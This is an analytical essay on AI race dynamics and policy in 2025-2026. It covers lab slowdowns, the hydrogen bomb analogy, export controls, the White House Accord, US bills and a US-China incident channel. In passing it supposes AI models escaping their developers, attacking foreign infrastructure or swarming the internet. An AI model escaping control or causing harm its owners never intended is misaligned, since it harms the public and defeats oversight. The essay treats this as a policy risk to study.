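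Of the possible explanations, the incident itself is best supported by timing. OpenAI stopped some work immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, and Amodei gives the incident as one of his two reasons. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in its own statement it listed the incident first among the developments behind them. But the employees asked for the means to slow down because AI was about to automate AI research, and their statement does not mention a security incident. Anthropic likewise said that no incident caused its delay in November. So the incident probably determined when OpenAI paused and what it fixed, while faster progress better explains why the call for a slowdown spread to companies that the incident had not affected.

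A commitment that a company makes early can also have some effect on its later behaviour. OpenAI's 2023 framework, written when no model was close to the threshold, required the company to slow down once it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra. OpenAI did so, but Anthropic had removed its comparable promise six months earlier. Two companies are too few to show how often early commitments have an effect.

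All these causes were present within about five months, in companies that watch and copy each other, so nobody can separate their effects precisely. Anthropic's share price doesn't help separate them either. It rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, which suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to cost much, but the shares had been trading for only eleven days and moved sharply for many reasons.

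A six-week delay is short enough to fit almost any of these explanations. January may provide a better test, because Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. If a rival has pulled ahead by then and Anthropic still waits, commercial advantage will be a much less plausible motive.

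## How governments behaved under the same uncertainty

Anthropic could at least test its own unreleased models before it delayed the next one. Governments have less evidence about a capability ceiling, although they can stop or subsidise a whole industry. American officials faced a comparable choice in 1949, when they had to decide whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb without knowing whether it would work.

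### The hydrogen bomb decision

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. Some scientists and officials wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which would be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In October, a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised the Atomic Energy Commission against it.

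Nobody yet had a design that clearly worked, but the committee thought a determined effort had a "better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years, so its equivalent of *p* was a little above one half. Its main objections were moral. Most members also thought the winner's advantage was small, because the United States could already answer a Soviet attack with atomic bombs. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested that countries pledge not to build the weapon. They thought this could work without inspectors because other countries would probably detect a test from far away.

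On 31 January 1950, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. By participants' accounts, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when his advisers said yes, he ended the meeting within minutes. New calculations that year indicated the leading design would probably fail. In early 1951, Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one that looked workable, and much of the scientific opposition faded. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the 1949 programme made so little technical sense that people could argue against wanting the bomb at all, but that the 1951 design was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that".

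The scientists behaved roughly as the theory predicts, since their restraint weakened when the prize began to look attainable. Truman's decision depended much more on the rival. That is also understandable, because in the extension of Tan's model a *p* of one half only doubles the prize a country should demand before racing. Restraint might have achieved little anyway. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness.

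AI differs from the hydrogen bomb in ways that matter for restraint. Truman could have stopped the American programme with one order, because the government owned it and it had no customers. A single test would show whether the bomb worked, whereas AI improves gradually. Nuclear tests also produce fallout that foreign governments can detect, but training runs don't. A hydrogen bomb destroys a city only if somebody decides to use it, while an AI system might cause a catastrophe that its owner never wanted.

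### Washington's view in 2025

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. It called for faster permits for data centres, fewer regulations and wider use of AI in government. It also called for research into how models work and how to control them, and for federal tests of whether the models could help people carry out cyber or biological attacks. The same day, Trump signed an order to promote exports of complete American AI packages to allies (VOA, *Trump Advances US Leadership in AI*).

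The case for most of this doesn't require a high *p*. If AI levels off soon, the country that has sold the most chips and software will still earn the most from it. Two White House advisers similarly described winning as a matter of market share.

In August, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, one of those advisers, David Sacks, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that the leading models had similar scores and companies kept overtaking each other, whereas people who feared a rapid takeoff had expected one model to improve itself and leave the others far behind. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved.

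Sacks was right about the scores, but they are evidence about the winner's advantage and the speed of progress, not about how high any ceiling is. A follower three months behind can stay close to the leader even if progress has no ceiling, and at first even if progress later accelerates sharply. GPT-5 was also a poor basis for Krishnan's conclusion, because it did not test a larger training run.

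### Export controls as a bet on scaling

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that in certain key technologies the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Chip controls maintain such a lead in AI only if more computing power continues to produce more capability.

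Suppose American developers have four times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and both countries' totals quadruple every year. If capability depends only on computing power, China is always a year behind. If better training methods also cut the computing power both countries need for a given result by two-thirds each year, China is less than seven months behind.

If AI capability has no ceiling, the United States keeps its seven-month lead over China for as long as the chip export controls hold. If there is a ceiling, China catches up seven months after the United States reaches it. If leading is worth $12 billion a year and lost chip sales cost $10 billion a year, the controls are worth keeping while the lead lasts. Once China has caught up at the ceiling, they cost $10 billion a year and bring no benefit.

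This example leaves out the chips that developers need to run finished models. Even if AI capabilities hit a ceiling, a country with more chips could run more copies, so the controls would still slow China's use of AI. But the controls also encourage China to build its own chips, which would shorten the American lead later.

Chinese developers have felt the chip shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek still came close to OpenAI's best released reasoning model a few months later, so the controls delayed it less than their supporters had hoped.

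Trump first tightened the controls, then loosened them. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25%. Officials argued that selling chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

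This policy fits the officials' stated beliefs better than any other American policy, because someone who expects no takeoff gives up little by selling chips and gains a market. But the sales also suited Nvidia, raised money for the government and helped in trade talks with China, which controls much of the world's supply of rare earths. So the administration could have made the same decision with a high *p*.

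### Trump's answer to the slowdown proposals

By September 2026 Trump was describing a much larger prize, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" after Amodei called for pacing, as Garekar reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). He dismissed the danger as "a hoax" and told a technology conference that "the robots are not going to be taking over the world". He wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president.

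Anyone who holds both views can ignore the ceiling. In the earlier formula for the gain from racing, let *B* be 20, *C* be 2 and *D*, the expected loss from added catastrophe risk, be zero. The gain is then 2 + 18*p*, which is positive at every value of *p*. A government needs to estimate *p* only if it accepts that racing could do serious harm.

Sacks instead accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect Anthropic from newer competitors. He said companies frightened by their own models could slow down without anyone's permission. He added that they had a selfish reason to do so, because a damaging cyberattack by one of their models could bring huge liability claims.

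Liability gives companies some reason for caution, but not enough when the risk is a worldwide catastrophe. Sacks's advice also overlooks the prisoner's dilemma, in which permission to slow down unilaterally doesn't help. His suspicion about motives is harder to dismiss.

The administration had already shown that it would block individual models. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that let companies decide whether the government would review their new models. That same month, Garekar reports, the government banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for about two weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It used export control law because it had no AI safety law to rely on. The ban reduced a leading American company's sales during what Trump calls a race, so it is stronger evidence that officials were concerned than his remarks about a hoax are that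 they were not.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Earlier that day he had promised never to "stifle" AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the accord's main terms. Each company will introduce internal controls, hire an independent auditor to test them and set up a board committee to review the results. The companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

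The one-page Accord allows for later laws but sets no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The signatories and the White House disagreed about what it had settled. In Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Amodei calls it only "a start", while Sacks says the companies are "accepting responsibility" for safety.

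By the end of December, each company should have an internal safety monitoring team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold its first board review. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

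Audits could help make pacing possible, because companies that want to slow down need to know that their rivals have too. But these auditors will examine each company's controls and report to that company's board, so rivals may learn nothing about the company's speed, which mattered most in Gan's model of racing labs.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could go further, though it has passed no comprehensive AI law. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress had made the proposals of Congress's own AI task force obsolete. The table lists the main bills before Congress in early December 2026. Details of the first three come from *The strongest AI bills yet*, by the publication Transformer, and details of the last come from the magazine Reason.

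| Proposal | Main provisions | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | A federal regulator that could block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Indirect |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Delays releases |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for unintended actions by models | Could limit how fast capabilities grow |
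| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A ban on superintelligence and on systems with certain earlier traits | Pauses advanced development |

The value of these bills depends on *p* to very different degrees. Requiring approval before release would be useful even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, because existing models can already break into computer systems. A ban on superintelligence would prevent nothing if superintelligence is impossible. A pause in advanced development would then do harm by delaying useful products.

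The SAFE AI Act lies between the two. It would give the government something like a real option, because officials could prepare now to limit speed and decide later whether to do it. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and Amodei fears that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. If he is right about the timing, the option would come too late for the first danger it might address.

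### China's plans for adoption and Alibaba's for superintelligence

Chinese policy puts more weight on using AI than on reaching a particular level of capability. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan covers industry, science, health care and public services.

A month later Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, told the company's annual cloud conference that AGI was certain to arrive and was only a beginning. He said the final goal was artificial superintelligence that improves itself and surpasses people. Alibaba was already planning to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, and Wu said it would add more.

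Taken at face value, Wu's forecast implies a *p* close to one. But he sells cloud computing, and customers who share his view will buy more of it. Alibaba's original budget was about $18 billion a year, less than a seventh of Amazon's capital spending in 2025. A limited supply of chips may explain part of that difference, so the lower spending doesn't prove that Alibaba privately doubts Wu's forecast.

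The official plan is compatible with almost any *p*, so it is only weak evidence that Chinese leaders have a low one. A government that expects AI to level off soon would promote wide adoption, because most of the remaining gains would come from using it, but adoption is also useful if capability keeps rising. A country that can't buy enough chips for the largest training runs also has a reason to stress adoption, whatever its leaders believe. Beijing has let companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek pursue AGI openly, and the plan doesn't rule out a secret state project.

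American policy depends heavily on how officials interpret this evidence. Trump's argument that the race has no second place rests on the assumption that China will race whatever the United States does. In a coordination game, restraint makes sense if the rival is likely enough to hold back too. Chinese restraint seems more likely if China mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals than if it is following Wu's plan.

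Amodei's proposal did little to build the necessary trust. According to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, Chinese state media called it an American containment strategy, Trump called it a conspiracy that helped China, and European governments refused to consider a halt. The Chinese suspicion is easy to understand. The United States has spent years trying to preserve its lead in chips through export controls, so it will struggle to persuade China that a joint slowdown is only about safety.

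### The US–China incident channel

The US and China did agree on smaller steps during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September 2026. They set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. In New York before the summit, economic officials had already discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

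Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States wanted to talk with China at a November summit in Shenzhen about a channel that either side could use to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving its own models. He also wanted to discuss exchanging standards for testing models, the broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). But EconoTimes pointed out in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

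Such a channel is worth having at almost any *p*. If an escaped American model attacked a Chinese power company tomorrow, a quick call could persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. If *p* is high, misunderstandings could be much more dangerous, including the kind that Drexler fears could lead to war. Because the channel requires so little of either government, we can infer almost nothing from the agreement about what they expect from AI.

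It may also fail when both sides need it most. A country that reports an escaped model reveals roughly how capable the model is, and perhaps how badly it guards its laboratories, so it may prefer to keep quiet, like the firms in Song and Zhao's patent race. A rule that required alerts above a fixed level of damage would give each side less discretion over whether to report, but it would still depend on their honesty.

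Neither leader presented the channel as a step towards slowing down. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), another report by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com. Trump said a few days later that he had not wanted to do anything with China, "because we're leading". Being ahead is a poor reason to avoid cooperation if the danger is shared, since an accident can harm the country that is ahead as much as the one behind.

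### Britain's call for human control

Britain has changed its emphasis more than once. In November 2023 it hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries signed a declaration that focused heavily on safety. In February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration, and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The summits moved in a similar direction. MeriTalk, an American publication on government technology, contrasts Bletchley with the 2026 New Delhi declaration, which stressed innovation and voluntary, industry-led measures.

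On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. According to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham has indicated that a British AI law should wait until countries agree on principles.

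His warning implies a fairly high *p*, or at least a belief that the question is urgent. Under the theory, Britain also has a second reason to favour restraint, because it has little chance of winning the race. In the earlier example with *D* at 30, racing was worthwhile only when *p* was below one sixth, or about 17%. For a country with no chance of winning, *B* is zero and the limit falls to about 6%. Britain and the United States could therefore agree on *p* and on the danger but still disagree about a slowdown.

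Asking other countries for an agreement also commits a government to little. A British law would immediately bind companies in Britain, including Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Passing one would show more conviction than a proposal for 2027, although it might drive investment away without slowing developers elsewhere.

### What drove policy

Between August 2025 and September 2026, the White House went from publicly describing AI as a technology with no takeoff in sight to calling it "bigger than the industrial revolution". Its main policy, to build quickly with few rules, hardly changed. The change of belief may be smaller than it looks, because different people made these statements and Trump was already talking of winning an AI race in 2025. His use of the term "super intelligence" isn't evidence of a change either, since the government now uses it for AI of every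 kind. Still, if estimates of the ceiling had been driving policy, a change this large should have visibly affected it.

Rivalry with China better explains the refusal to slow down. Trump gives it as his reason, and it applies whether or not AI is about to level off. It doesn't explain why he agreed to sell China better chips. That decision is easier to attribute to trade and Nvidia's interests.

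The industry was divided. The heads of several leading AI developers supported pacing, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips, dismissed the risks as overblown. The president sided with Huang. He also had an economic reason to do so, because spending on data centres had sped up growth and lifted the stock market, as Rugaber and colleagues note. A government in that position has reason to play down both the danger, which could lead to restrictions, and any sign of a capability ceiling, which could frighten investors.

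Public opinion and the summer's security incidents best explain the timing of the Accord. Voters were turning against AI and data centres before the November midterm elections, and at the same White House meeting executives agreed to help more with schools or energy costs near their sites. Electoral pressure can't fully explain the timing, because the White House announced the Accord's first deadlines a month after the vote. Britain's call also came after months of public alarm, although Burnham's stated reason was the prospect of AI that improves itself.

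Officials' private beliefs may still have mattered. Intelligence agencies may have seen unpublished evidence, and a government might exaggerate its confidence to impress a rival or hide its alarm to avoid a panic. Decisions that require sacrifices reveal more about what officials believe than speeches do. If American leaders believed that AI was close to the decisive level, they would have strong reasons to stop sales of advanced chips to China and demand access to companies' unreleased models, even while they kept telling voters that there was nothing to fear.
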